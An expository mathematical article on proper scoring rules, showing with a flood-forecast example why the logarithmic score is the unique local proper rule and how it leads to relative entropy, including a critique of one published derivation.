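# Proper scoring rules, weighted relative entropy and honest reporting

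## Scoring rules and when they reward honesty

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast after the event. The forecaster assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the rule turns those probabilities and the actual outcome into a number. Weather services use scoring rules to check their forecasts, and economists use them to find out what people believe. Public forecasting sites use them to rank contributors, with Good Judgment Open applying the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic score, according to a review by Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

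Scoring forecasts can change what forecasters report. Brier, of the United States Weather Bureau, complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that forecasters were tempted into "hedging" or "playing the system", because working out how a forecast would score is often easier than working out the weather. A scoring rule is proper if no other report gives a forecaster a better expected score than stating what she believes. The theory of proper scoring rules covers which functions have this property, how much a false report worsens the expected score under each, and whether the property still holds when some outcomes matter more than others, as a major flood matters more than a dry day.

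### Beliefs, reports and expected loss

Suppose a forecaster has to publish, every evening, the chances of flooding on a river the next day. The outcome will be no flood, a minor flood or a major flood. After looking at the gauges and the rain radar, she thinks these have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Those numbers are her belief, p, and the numbers she publishes are her report, q. Both are probability distributions (no entry is negative, and the entries sum to one), but q need not equal p. Whoever grades her sees only q and, a day later, the outcome y.

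The scoring rule here is always a loss, so lower is better. Since she has to choose her report before the river has done anything, the most she can do is compare expected losses. For a given report she works out the loss she would suffer under each outcome, multiplies each loss by the probability she herself gives that outcome, and adds up:

expected loss = 0.5 × (loss if no flood) + 0.3 × (loss if minor flood) + 0.2 × (loss if major flood)

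Her belief enters this sum only through the multipliers, and her report only through the losses.

A scoring rule is proper if, for every belief p, the report q = p has the lowest expected loss under p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. The condition must hold for every belief because the person who sets the rule does not know what the forecaster believes, and so cannot rely on a rule that makes honesty optimal for only some beliefs.

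The difference between proper and strictly proper is easiest to see in a rule that depends only on whether the outcome the report ranks first occurs. Let the loss be 0 if it does and 1 if it does not. Our forecaster expects to lose 0.5 if she reports her true beliefs, and no report has a lower expected loss. But she also expects to lose 0.5 if she reports 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, or anything else that ranks "no flood" first, so she has no reason to take care over the exact numbers. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, class this zero-one score as proper but not strictly proper.

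### How a reasonable-looking score makes exaggeration pay

The linear score is an obvious way to grade a forecaster, and its flaw is hard to see at first. Her loss is 1 − q(y), where q(y) is the probability she gave to the outcome that happened. A forecaster who gave that outcome 0.9 loses 0.1, and one who gave it 0.2 loses 0.8.

If she reports her belief, she loses 0.5 when there is no flood, 0.7 after a minor flood and 0.8 after a major one. Her expected loss is 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.62. If she announces that there will certainly be no flood, she loses 0 when there is no flood and 1 after a flood of either kind, so her expected loss is 0.5, which is 0.12 lower than if she reports honestly.

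To see why, suppose she shifts 0.01 of probability from "major flood" to "no flood". This lowers her loss by 0.01 if there is no flood, which she thinks has probability 0.5, and raises it by 0.01 if there is a major flood, which she thinks has probability 0.2. Her expected loss therefore falls by 0.003. Because the loss is linear in the reported probability, each further shift of the same size lowers her expected loss by the same amount, so she keeps shifting probability until the most likely outcome has all of it.

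The same thing happens with continuous quantities such as temperature, where the forecast is a density curve. Gneiting and Raftery show that a forecaster whose belief is the standard bell curve can expect a better linear score by reporting a flat density over a narrow band around the peak than by reporting that belief. They also point to an improper score that Wilson, Burrows and Lanzinger proposed for weather forecasts in 1999. It resembles the linear score and adds up the forecast density in a neighbourhood of the observed value.

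### The logarithmic and Brier scores

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability reported for the outcome that occurred: loss = −ln q(y). An honest report costs our forecaster 0.693 if there is no flood, 1.204 after a minor flood and 1.609 after a major one. Her expected loss is

0.5 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 1.609 ≈ 1.030 nits

where a nit (many authors write "nat") is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Logarithms to base 2 would give the same quantity as about 1.485 bits. Like the linear score, this one depends on the report only through the probability of what happened; among strictly proper rules for three or more outcomes it is essentially alone in that, for reasons that need an argument of their own.

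The Brier score depends on every probability in the report. For each outcome, it squares the difference between the reported probability and 1 (if that outcome occurred) or 0 (if it did not), then adds the squares. The honest report's loss is (1 − 0.5)² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 if no flood occurs, 0.78 if a minor flood occurs, and 0.98 if a major flood occurs. Weighting these losses by their probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives an expected loss of 0.19 + 0.234 + 0.196 = 0.62.

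Now repeat the small shift of probability from "major flood" to "no flood", starting from the honest report. Under the logarithmic score, the change in loss is roughly the amount shifted divided by the probability already there. The gain is worth 0.5 × (0.01/0.5) and the cost 0.2 × (0.01/0.2). Both are 0.01, so to a first approximation the trade is neutral. If she has already overstated "no flood", the gain shrinks, the cost grows, and the trade turns against her. The Brier score gets to the same balance by another route. Multiplying out its squares gives

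loss = 1 − 2q(y) + Σq²

where the last term is the sum of the squared reported probabilities. The part with q(y) is linear, as in the bad rule above, but the forecaster pays Σq² whatever happens, and that sum grows as she piles probability onto one outcome.

The table gives her expected loss for four reports, always under the same belief of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Report (no flood, minor, major) | Linear | Logarithmic | Brier |
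|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (honest) | 0.620 | 1.030 | 0.620 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.570 | 1.122 | 0.680 |
| one third each | 0.667 | 1.099 | 0.667 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.500 | infinite | 1.000 |

The honest row is the lowest in the last two columns, but those columns show expected losses, and a dishonest report can still score better on a single day. On a day without a flood, the forecaster who reported 0.7 loses 0.357 on the logarithmic score and the honest one loses 0.693. In practice, people who compare forecasters therefore average the score over many occasions. Some weather is easier to predict than other weather, so these averages are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, as Gneiting and Raftery note.

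### What a false report costs

Four reports prove nothing about all the others. For the logarithmic score, take the expected loss from reporting q and subtract the expected loss from reporting the truth:

Σ p × (−ln q) − Σ p × (−ln p) = Σ p ln(p/q)

The right-hand side is the relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the expected extra logarithmic loss from reporting q when one believes p. For the report 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 it is 0.092 nits, the difference between 1.122 and 1.030 in the table. Outcomes she believes impossible add nothing to the sum, but the sum is infinite if she reports zero probability for an outcome she believes possible, as in the bottom row.

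Relative entropy is never negative because ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. For each outcome she thinks possible, setting x = q/p gives ln(p/q) ≥ 1 − q/p, and multiplying by p gives p ln(p/q) ≥ p − q. Over those outcomes, the p's sum to 1 and the q's sum to at most 1, so the relative entropy is at least zero. It equals zero only if q = p for each of those outcomes, which means she is honest. The logarithmic score is therefore strictly proper.

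For the Brier score, averaging the multiplied-out formula over her belief gives 1 − 2Σpq + Σq². The honest report gives 1 − Σp². Their difference is

Σ(p − q)²

which is the squared distance between belief and report, and a sum of squares vanishes only when every term does. For 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 the terms are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which make up the 0.06 between 0.68 and 0.62.

The linear and Brier scores both give 0.62 for an honest report because honesty has expected loss 1 − Σp² under both. The difference between them is easiest to see on a graph. The honest expected loss can be plotted as a surface above the space of possible beliefs. If one report q is held fixed while the belief varies, its expected loss is a weighted average, so its graph is a plane, which meets the surface where the belief equals q. If the rule is proper, no plane can dip below the surface, since q would then have a lower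 expected loss than the honest report for some belief. Each plane must therefore rest on the surface from above, so the surface must be concave (bulge upwards). The Brier score's planes do rest on it, but the linear score's planes have half the slope they need and cut through it, except when q gives every outcome the same probability.

Gneiting and Raftery prove in general that, subject to mild conditions on infinite scores, a rule is proper exactly when it arises from a concave surface and its supporting planes, and strictly proper exactly when the surface has no flat stretches. (They work with rewards rather than penalties, so their surfaces are convex.) They name the version for finitely many outcomes after McCarthy and Savage. It follows that every bounded concave function of the belief generates a proper rule, so requiring propriety still leaves a very large choice of rules.

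Waghmare and Ziegel note that multiplying a scoring rule's loss by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, does not change the best report, so neither change affects honesty. The base of the logarithm therefore does not matter, since changing it only multiplies the loss by a constant. Similarly, charging a forecaster a flat fee whenever a major flood occurs has no effect on what she should say. The multiplier must be the same for all outcomes.

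### What propriety assumes

Under a proper scoring rule, honest reporting is optimal for a reporter who has a definite belief and cares only about minimizing her expected loss. Economists call such a reporter risk-neutral. If the loss comes out of her pay, she is indifferent between a certain loss of 1 and an even chance of losing 0 or 2. In *Dual Scoring*, Chambers, Healy and Lambert include risk neutrality in their description of what proper scoring rules are for in economics, while Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, calls it an implicit assumption. The theorem does not cover a forecaster who dreads one very bad score or wants people to evacuate, so her case needs separate treatment.

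Nelson and Bessler (1989), in *Subjective Probabilities and Scoring Rules*, tested in the laboratory whether people misreport strategically under an improper rule, as theory predicts. They included only subjects who had passed a test for linear utility, the technical form of risk neutrality. Over many rounds, these subjects behaved as predicted, although inexperienced ones sometimes missed the best strategy at the start. This seems good reason to take improper rules seriously as a practical danger, at least where people are graded repeatedly. Because of the screening, the experiment provides little evidence about people who would not pass the test.

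The forecaster must also care about the score itself rather than something computed from it. Meteorologists often convert scores into skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast (usually the long-run climate average) by the improvement a perfect forecast would achieve. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier skill score, however, Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

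### Origins and conventions

Brier's paper works from ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain. They scored 0.19, on a scale from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for forecasts that are certain and wrong every time. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and Brier noted that a forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another would have done best to say 0.3 each time, for a score of 0.42. Saying 0.2 each time would have scored 0.44. The difference of 0.02 is again the squared distance. A section of the Weather Bureau had by then been trying the score on six-hour rain forecasts for some months. Brier attributed most of the early criticism to misunderstanding, or to disillusion at "finding so little ability" to forecast rain with confidence.

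The logarithmic score goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952. Gneiting and Raftery also trace the general idea of proper scoring rules to Good, while Waghmare and Ziegel credit its first clear statement to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, the designer of the programming language Lisp. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he "will tell you his actual subjective probabilities". McCarthy had also wanted the weatherman to carry out whatever experiments his client would have chosen, and found that the solution amounted to selling the weatherman the client's business together with a fair side bet on the weather. The word "proper" apparently dates from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Murphy. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage made scoring rules part of the foundations of subjective probability and gave the representation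 by convex functions that now carries his name.

These sources differ in sign, scale and notation. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximise, so their logarithmic score is ln q(y). Waghmare and Ziegel treat scores as penalties and say that most recent work does too. For a yes-or-no event, Brier summed the squared gaps over both classes, whereas Ziegel (2025), in lecture slides titled *Proper scoring rules*, follows the common practice of counting only the gap for the event itself, which halves every score. Gneiting and Raftery also write p for the report and q for the belief when they define the divergence, reversing the letters used here. Swapping belief and report in the flood example changes the relative entropy from 0.092 nits to 0.085.

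## Why a score that looks only at the outcome must be logarithmic

If a proper scoring rule must also be local, the only choice is the logarithmic score, apart from some constants. A scoring rule is local if it depends on the report only through the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The linear and logarithmic scores are local, but the Brier score is not, because its term Σq² can change when the forecaster moves probability between two outcomes that did not happen. A local rule may still treat outcomes differently, such as by using one formula on dry days and another after a flood.

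*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2019) calls a proper rule "honest" and a local rule "fair", since a local rule rewards a forecaster for what happened and not for what could have happened. Its formal definition of a local rule is looser than this description. It lets the loss depend on the whole report as well as on the probability of the outcome, so the Brier score meets it. The logarithmic score is unique only under the stricter definition used here.

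### Arguments for and against locality

The main argument for locality comes from Bayes' theorem. Suppose two models of the river seem equally credible, and one gives a major flood probability 0.2 while the other gives it 0.05. If a major flood then occurs, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds between the models by 0.2/0.05, so the first becomes four times as credible as the second. How each model divided its remaining probability between "no flood" and "minor flood" does not affect this result. The logarithmic score makes the same comparison on a logarithmic scale, since the models' losses are 1.609 and 2.996, which differ by ln 4.

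Leike and Enßlin (2016), in *Optimal Belief Approximation*, therefore treat locality as a property of Bayesian reasoning in general. They contrast this with the p-value, which is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if a hypothesis is true, so most of the data that enter it were never observed.

The argument is convincing for deciding which model to believe, but weaker for judging how useful a forecast was. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities for no flood, minor flood and major flood. The first reports (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and the second reports (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). After a major flood, both lose 1.609 on the logarithmic score, although the first had put the chance of some flood at 30% and the second at 90%. An emergency planner would much rather have had the second report.

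Waghmare and Ziegel make this objection for numerical quantities such as temperature. The logarithmic score penalises a forecast harshly if its density at the observed value is too low, however much probability lay close by. They contrast it with the continuous ranked probability score, the score meteorologists use most for such quantities. At each point, this score takes the forecast probability of a value no higher than that point, subtracts 1 if the observed value was no higher and 0 if it was higher, and squares the difference. It then adds up the squares over all points. If the three flood outcomes are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the two reports score 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13 and 0.01 + 0.64 = 0.65, so the second does better. The Brier score gives both 1.14. It is not local either, but it ignores the order of the outcomes, which a score must use to reward near misses.

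A defender of locality can reply that the rest of the report is tested when other outcomes occur. If a minor flood occurs, the first report loses 2.303 and the second 0.357. Over a long record, a forecaster who spreads the remaining probability badly is penalized each time a neglected outcome occurs. With a short record or very rare outcomes, this may never happen, and the objection still mostly holds. The dispute is about how to rank imperfect forecasts, since the logarithmic, Brier and continuous ranked probability scores are all strictly proper.

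### The proof

Write Lₛ(x) for the loss when outcome s occurs and the report gave it probability x. Locality means that the loss depends on nothing else. Assume for now that each Lₛ has a derivative, Lₛ′, and consider only beliefs that give every outcome some probability. The expected loss is

Σ pₛ Lₛ(qₛ)

and propriety requires it to be lowest at q = p.

Start from the honest report and shift a tiny amount ε of probability from outcome t to outcome s. To a first approximation the expected loss changes by

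ε × [pₛ Lₛ′(pₛ) − pₜ Lₜ′(pₜ)]

If the bracket is not zero, a small shift in one direction or the other lowers the expected loss, so honesty is not optimal. The product pₛ Lₛ′(pₛ) must therefore be the same for every outcome. Textbook proofs derive this condition with a Lagrange multiplier, which is used for minimising under a constraint. For the logarithmic score, the derivative is −1/x, so the product is −1 for every outcome. For the linear score, the derivative is −1, so a forecaster whose belief is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets products of −0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. Because these products differ, the forecaster can lower the expected loss by exaggerating.

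So far the common value could still vary from one belief to another. With three or more outcomes it cannot. Fix the probability of the first outcome at 0.1. The second can then have any probability between 0 and 0.9, while the third takes up the slack. Throughout this range, p₂ L₂′(p₂) has to equal p₁ L₁′(p₁), which stays put because p₁ stays put. So the function x L₂′(x) is constant for x between 0 and 0.9. Fixing p₁ at 0.01 extends the range to 0.99, and smaller values extend it as close to 1 as one likes. The ranges overlap, so the constant is the same in all of them. The argument works equally well for the other outcomes, and since their products must agree with one another, a single constant serves for all of them. Call it −C. Then

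Lₛ′(x) = −C/x, and hence Lₛ(x) = −C ln x + Dₛ

where Dₛ is a constant of integration.

The score is strictly proper exactly when C is positive, because the expected extra loss from reporting q instead of p is C times the relative entropy. If C is zero, the report has no effect on the loss, and if C is negative, the honest report has the highest expected loss.

Dₛ can differ between outcomes because each one comes from a separate integration. It adds a fixed amount to the score for outcome s, whatever the report. C must be the same for every outcome because the outcomes' products must be equal. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2012) states the theorem in this form, with an additive term that can vary with the outcome and a single multiplier. Weighting the score by importance would make the multiplier vary too. If the multiplier for major floods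 were doubled, for example, the products would be −1, −1 and −2, and the honest report would no longer be optimal.

Statisticians usually cite Bernardo (1979), *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, for this theorem. Bernardo was studying the design of experiments, and showed that choosing an experiment for the information it should yield is a special case of choosing it for its expected utility, given a suitable decision problem and a "reasonable constraint on the utility function". *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2022) instead credits Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, who were looking for ways to mark tests so that a student does best by honestly stating how probable she thinks each answer is. They assumed that the loss is differentiable, as the proof above does. *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* shows that this assumption is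 unnecessary, so even a function with kinks or jumps cannot be an alternative local score.

### Why the proof fails for yes-or-no events

If there are only two outcomes, say "flood" and "no flood", the first probability fixes the second. A rule that depends on the whole report then depends on nothing more than the probability of what happened, so every score is local. The proof breaks down at the step where one probability stays fixed while another varies. All that remains is the condition

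p L₁′(p) = (1 − p) L₂′(1 − p)

which ties the two loss functions together but leaves one of them free. Choose any L₁ that falls as the reported probability rises, and the condition gives the slope of the L₂ that goes with it. The slope of the expected loss at report q then works out as L₁′(q) × (p − q)/(1 − q). Since L₁′ is negative, the expected loss falls until q reaches p and rises afterwards. The resulting rule is strictly proper. Shuford and colleagues gave a method for producing "a virtually inexhaustible number of scoring systems" for questions with two possible answers.

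The best-known example is the squared gap (1 − x)², where x is the probability given to what happened. For two outcomes this is half the Brier score. The products of probability and slope are then −2p(1 − p) for both outcomes, so honesty is optimal. With three outcomes the same formula is improper. The forecaster who believes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has products of −0.5, −0.42 and −0.32. Her best report is about 0.613, 0.355 and 0.032, which gives a major flood a 3% chance when she believes the chance is 20%. The expected loss of this report is 0.387, against 0.400 for honesty.

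The exception applies to many forecasting questions, including the rain forecasts for which Brier devised his score, because they are yes-or-no questions. For these, locality alone is no reason to prefer the logarithmic score to the Brier score.

A disguised form of the exception can also occur with three outcomes. Dawid and colleagues consider a wider notion of locality, in which the loss may depend on the probabilities of the outcome and its designated neighbours. If minor and major floods are neighbours of each other and "no flood" has none, the squared gap for the event "flood or no flood" is proper and local in this sense, but does not involve logarithms. It is not strictly proper, because it ignores how the forecaster divides her probability between minor and major floods.

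### Excluding the exception with a reference measure

Leike and Enßlin wanted a result that also holds when there are only two outcomes. They looked for a loss function to quantify how embarrassing it would be to have communicated an approximate belief q once the truth is known. Their proof modifies Bernardo's, mainly by making the loss depend on the ratio q(y)/m(y), where the reference measure m assigns a positive number to each outcome.

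They introduced m so that the loss would not depend on how finely someone divides the outcomes. Suppose the river authority starts recording daytime and nighttime minor floods separately, and the forecaster splits her 0.3 into 0.15 and 0.15. Her logarithmic loss after a minor flood rises from 1.204 to 1.897, although she knows no less about the river. Splitting m in the same way, from 1 into 0.5 and 0.5, keeps the ratio at 0.3 and the loss at 1.204.

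Leike and Enßlin then require honesty to be optimal for every choice of m, with one and the same function L. Write x for the ratio p(s)/m(s). The condition from the proof becomes

x L′(x) = the same value for every outcome

With two outcomes, one probability still determines the other. But because we can choose m to make either ratio any positive number, the first ratio can stay fixed while the second varies, just as the probabilities could with three outcomes. Therefore x L′(x) is constant, and L(x) = −C ln x + D.

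This premise excludes even the squared gap, which is proper when m is 1 for both outcomes. Suppose the forecaster believes that flood and no flood are equally likely, and m is 2 for flood and 1 for no flood. If she reports a probability q of a flood, her loss is (1 − q/2)² if there is a flood and q² if there is not. Her expected loss is smallest when she reports 0.4 rather than 0.5, so the squared gap is not proper for this m.

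Bernardo's version, as later authors state it, lets the loss function vary with the outcome, so the result contains a separate Dₛ for each outcome. Leike and Enßlin use one function for all outcomes, to exclude from the start losses that are biased towards some of them. This difference largely disappears in the result, because −C ln(q/m) equals −C ln q + C ln m, and the second term, like Dₛ, depends on the outcome but not on the report. Leike and Enßlin also need less than full propriety, since their derivation uses only the condition that the expected loss is stationary at the honest report.

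Whether their premise is reasonable depends on the problem. Leike and Enßlin concede that coordinate independence is trivial for a finite set of outcomes and that m may then seem superfluous. They defend it by appealing to the splitting of events and to a general principle that different routes to an answer must agree. This defense is persuasive for continuous quantities, where a density changes with the units and some reference is unavoidable. A weather service that grades rain forecasts with the Brier score has two fixed outcomes and no second measure, so it can reject the premise without being inconsistent.

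Neither version fixes C and D. Leike and Enßlin get from the score to relative entropy by also requiring that an honest report have an expected loss of zero. Enßlin and colleagues returned to this step in 2024.

### Scores that also use slope and curvature

A forecast of a continuous quantity, such as tomorrow's river level, is a density curve. Under strict locality, the score depends on the forecast only through the curve's height at the observed level. If the score can also depend on the curve's slope and curvature at that point, it still ignores distant parts of the forecast, but the uniqueness result no longer holds.

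The best-known example comes from work by Aapo Hyvärinen in 2005 on fitting statistical models. For a single quantity, his score is

loss = q″(y)/q(y) − ½ (q′(y)/q(y))²

where q′ and q″ are the first and second derivatives of the reported density. An equivalent form is the second derivative of ln q plus half the square of its first derivative. The score is low if the observed value lies near a sharp peak of the density, and high if it lies on a steep slope.

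Suppose the forecaster's belief about the river level is a bell curve centred on 2 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5. If she reports it, her loss is −4 + 8(y − 2)², which is −4 if the level is 2 metres and +4 if it is 3 metres. Her expected loss is −2. If she claims more precision than she has and reports a standard deviation of 0.25, her expected loss rises to 16, and if she reports a standard deviation of 1, it rises to −0.875. In general, the expected extra loss is half the squared difference between the slopes of ln p and ln q, averaged under her belief. This extra loss cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the slopes agree everywhere, which makes the two densities the same. The score is therefore strictly proper, provided that the densities behave well enough at the ends of their range.

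The logarithmic score uses the height of the density, so the curve must first be scaled to a total area of one. Finding the scale factor, or normalising constant, requires integrating the whole curve, which can be impossible in practice for complicated models. The Hyvärinen score contains only the ratios q′/q and q″/q, which don't change if the curve is multiplied by a constant. In this respect it is more local than the logarithmic score, whose value depends on the rest of the curve through the scale factor.

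Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules*, studied scores that may use any finite number of derivatives of the density. They call the highest derivative the order of the rule, so the logarithmic score has order 0 and the Hyvärinen score order 2. Every proper rule they obtain is a multiple of the logarithmic score plus a part that needs no normalising constant. Rules of this second kind exist for every even order from 2 upwards but for no odd order. Each is built from a generating function of the density and its first t derivatives, and in general the resulting score contains derivatives up to order 2t. If the term with the highest derivative drops out, the generating function can be rewritten with one derivative fewer, which lowers the order of the score to 2t − 2 or less, so the order is always even.

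*Local proper scoring rules of order two* (Ehm and Gneiting, 2012) completely characterises the second-order rules, and the Hyvärinen score is one of many such rules.

Rules of this kind also exist for whole numbers, with neighbouring values in place of derivatives. Dawid and colleagues use one to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Somebody catches a fish at random, tags it and puts it back, c times in all. The number of fish never caught is unknown, so the data come from a distribution with its zero class missing, and that distribution's normalising constant prevents an explicit maximum likelihood estimate. A score built from ratios of neighbouring probabilities avoids the constant. It estimates the average number of catches per fish as (c − f₁)/n, where n is the number of different fish caught and f₁ the number caught exactly once. If 100 catches yield 64 fish once, 12 twice and 4 three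 times, the estimate is 36/80 = 0.45 catches per fish, or about 222 fish in the lake. Solving the maximum likelihood equation numerically gives about 215.

In machine learning, fitting a model by minimising the Hyvärinen score goes by the name of score matching, and Waghmare and Ziegel regard it as the basis of many recent advances in generative modelling. The original method can fail for quantities confined to a bounded region, such as proportions that must sum to one, because the density need not fade out at the edge. Shetty, Mahajan and Seelamantula (2026), in *Generalised Score Matching on Convex Domains*, deal with this by a weight w that can shrink towards the boundary. In one dimension their loss is

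w × [(ln q)″ + ½ ((ln q)′)²] + w′ × (ln q)′

The bracket is the Hyvärinen score. The last term, which involves the slope of the weight, keeps the honest report optimal, and Shetty and colleagues prove that the whole loss is a strictly proper local rule of order two for densities that meet their boundary conditions. They tested two such weights on simulated data from a truncated bell curve and from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard model for proportions). In each model, one of the two had the lowest median error in at least 42 of 50 configurations. They compared these weights only with other forms of score matching, so the experiment helps in choosing a weight but doesn't show whether the Hyvärinen score beats the logarithmic one.

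## Calibration and the step from a score to relative entropy

Under the logarithmic score, an honest forecaster expects some loss unless she is certain of the outcome, whereas the relative entropy of an honest report is zero. Leike and Enßlin remove this difference by requiring that an honest report have zero expected loss. This requirement is called calibration in derivations of relative entropy, but weather forecasters use the word to mean something else.

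### Two meanings of calibration

A forecaster is frequency-calibrated if the events to which she gives a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Zero-loss calibration is instead a property of a loss function. It requires an honest report to have an expected loss of zero according to the forecaster's own beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are accurate.

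Suppose a river has a dry season and a wet season of equal length. The chance of a flood is 0.1 on each dry-season day and 0.5 on each wet-season day. A forecaster who knows this but says 0.3 every day is frequency-calibrated, since floods occur on 30% of all days, but she isn't honest. Compared with reporting her true beliefs, she expects an extra logarithmic loss of 0.116 nats per day in the dry season and 0.087 in the wet season, or 0.102 on average.

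A second forecaster believes the chances are 0.1 and 0.7 and reports those numbers. Her expected extra loss under her own beliefs is zero. But floods occur on only half the days for which she reports 70%, so she is not frequency-calibrated.

Meteorologists split a forecaster's average score into parts, one of which measures frequency calibration. In the form that Waghmare and Ziegel give,

expected loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

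Miscalibration is the average divergence between the forecast and how often the event happens when the forecaster says that. Discrimination measures how far those frequencies differ from the overall rate, and uncertainty is the expected loss of someone who always reports the overall rate. For the river, the logarithmic score gives these values:

| Daily report (dry, wet) | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Expected loss |
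|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| 0.1, 0.7 | 0.044 | 0.102 | 0.611 | 0.553 |
| 0.1, 0.5 | 0 | 0.102 | 0.611 | 0.509 |

The overconfident forecaster scores better than the one who says 0.3 every day, because distinguishing between the seasons improves the score here more than the exaggeration lowers it. Frequency calibration alone is therefore a poor guide to the value of a forecast.

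### What zero-loss calibration changes

The expected logarithmic loss of an honest report, −Σ p ln p, is the entropy of the forecaster's belief. Zero-loss calibration subtracts this entropy from the expected loss of every possible report, which leaves the relative entropy.

Her entropy depends on her belief, not her report, so subtracting it cannot change which report is best. Leike and Enßlin therefore treat zero-loss calibration as optional. Locality and propriety already rank the possible reports, and calibration adds a rating of how good each one is. In their derivation, the loss depends on the ratio of the report to a reference measure m, and calibration forces m to equal the belief p.

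For continuous quantities, the rating has the practical advantage of not depending on the units, whereas the logarithmic loss does. Take a forecaster whose belief about the river level is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If she works in metres, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.726 nits. In centimetres, every density is a hundred times smaller, so the expected loss rises by ln 100 to 5.331 nits. If she instead reports a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, her expected loss is 1.533 nits in metres and 6.138 nits in centimetres. The difference between the two reports is the relative entropy, which is 0.807 nits in either unit. Enßlin, Weidinger and Frank (2024), in *Attention to Entropic Communication*, prove that relative entropy is unchanged by any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. But they call calibration more of an aesthetic requirement, since it isn't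 needed to determine the sender's choice.

After the subtraction, the loss for outcome y is ln(p(y)/q(y)), which depends on the forecaster's belief p, and a weather service does not know that belief. If the service asked her to state it separately, she could repeat her report q and have zero loss every day. Choosing another strictly proper scoring rule does not avoid this problem, because the honest expected loss under any such rule is a strictly concave function of the belief and so cannot be zero for every belief. Any strictly proper loss with zero-loss calibration must therefore depend on the belief as well as on the report and the outcome.

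### Four premises for relative entropy

Enßlin and colleagues study a sender, Alice, who wants to inform a receiver, Bob, about a situation that neither of them knows for certain. Alice believes p, and her message will leave Bob with the belief q. Her loss measures how badly she has informed him once the situation has come about. Since she calculates this loss for her own use, it can depend on her belief. They place four requirements on it:

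- Analytical: near every point of its domain, the loss equals a convergent Taylor series.
- Local: of everything Alice led Bob to expect, only the probability for the situation that occurred affects her loss.
- Proper: if she can, Alice should prefer to pass on her actual belief.
- Calibrated: the expected loss of doing so is zero.

They claim that relative entropy is the only expected loss that satisfies all four, up to a constant factor. Their proof follows the one for local scoring rules, with one change. Write x for p(s) and y for q(s), where s is the situation that occurs. The loss is now a function L(s, x, y) of both probabilities. For honesty to be optimal, the expected loss must be stationary at q = p, which gives

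slope of L in y, at y = x: λ/x

where λ is the same for every situation. Enßlin and colleagues solve this by L = λ ln y + c(s, x), and calibration then determines c.

They make a sign error when they set λ to +1 and say that the positive sign makes honesty a minimum. With λ = +1, calibration would give L = ln(q/p), whose expectation is minus the relative entropy, so honesty would be the worst choice. Their final formula has ln(p/q), which requires λ = −1. Changing the sign corrects this step and leaves their result unchanged.

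The more serious difficulty is that the condition holds only at y = x. Leike and Enßlin's loss contained a single probability, so varying the belief gave the slope at every value of that probability. With two probabilities, varying the belief gives the slope in y only along the line y = x. Enßlin and colleagues noticed that their solution strictly applies only in an infinitesimal neighbourhood of that line, and they added the analytical requirement to extend it. But a Taylor series in y needs every derivative at the starting point, and propriety supplies only the first. The higher derivatives can still take any values that keep honesty optimal.

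### A loss that meets all four premises

The following counterexample comes from no published source, so here is the working in full. Let Alice's loss be

L = ½(q/p)² − 2(q/p) + 3/2

where p and q are the probabilities of the situation that occurred, and suppose that her belief gives every situation some probability. The loss is analytical, because it is a polynomial in q whose coefficients are powers of 1/p. It is local in the sense of the proof, since no other probabilities enter. Setting q = p gives ½ − 2 + 3/2 = 0, so it is calibrated. Its slope in q is q/p² − 2/p, which equals −1/p at q = p, exactly as for the logarithmic loss.

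To check that honesty is the true minimum, take the expectation:

Σ p × L = ½ Σ q²/p − 2 + 3/2 = ½ Σ (q − p)²/p

This is half the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is positive unless q = p. The loss is therefore strictly proper and meets all four premises, but its expectation isn't relative entropy.

Alice would sometimes choose a different message if she used this loss. The table compares three reports under the belief (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

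| Report (no flood, minor, major) | Relative entropy | Half the chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.082 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.117 | 0.140 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | infinite | 0.127 |

If Alice could send only one of the last two, she would overstate the danger of a major flood under relative entropy and rule one out under the chi-squared divergence. The choice of divergence would make no difference to an honest Alice who could send any message, but the theory is meant for senders who have to compromise.

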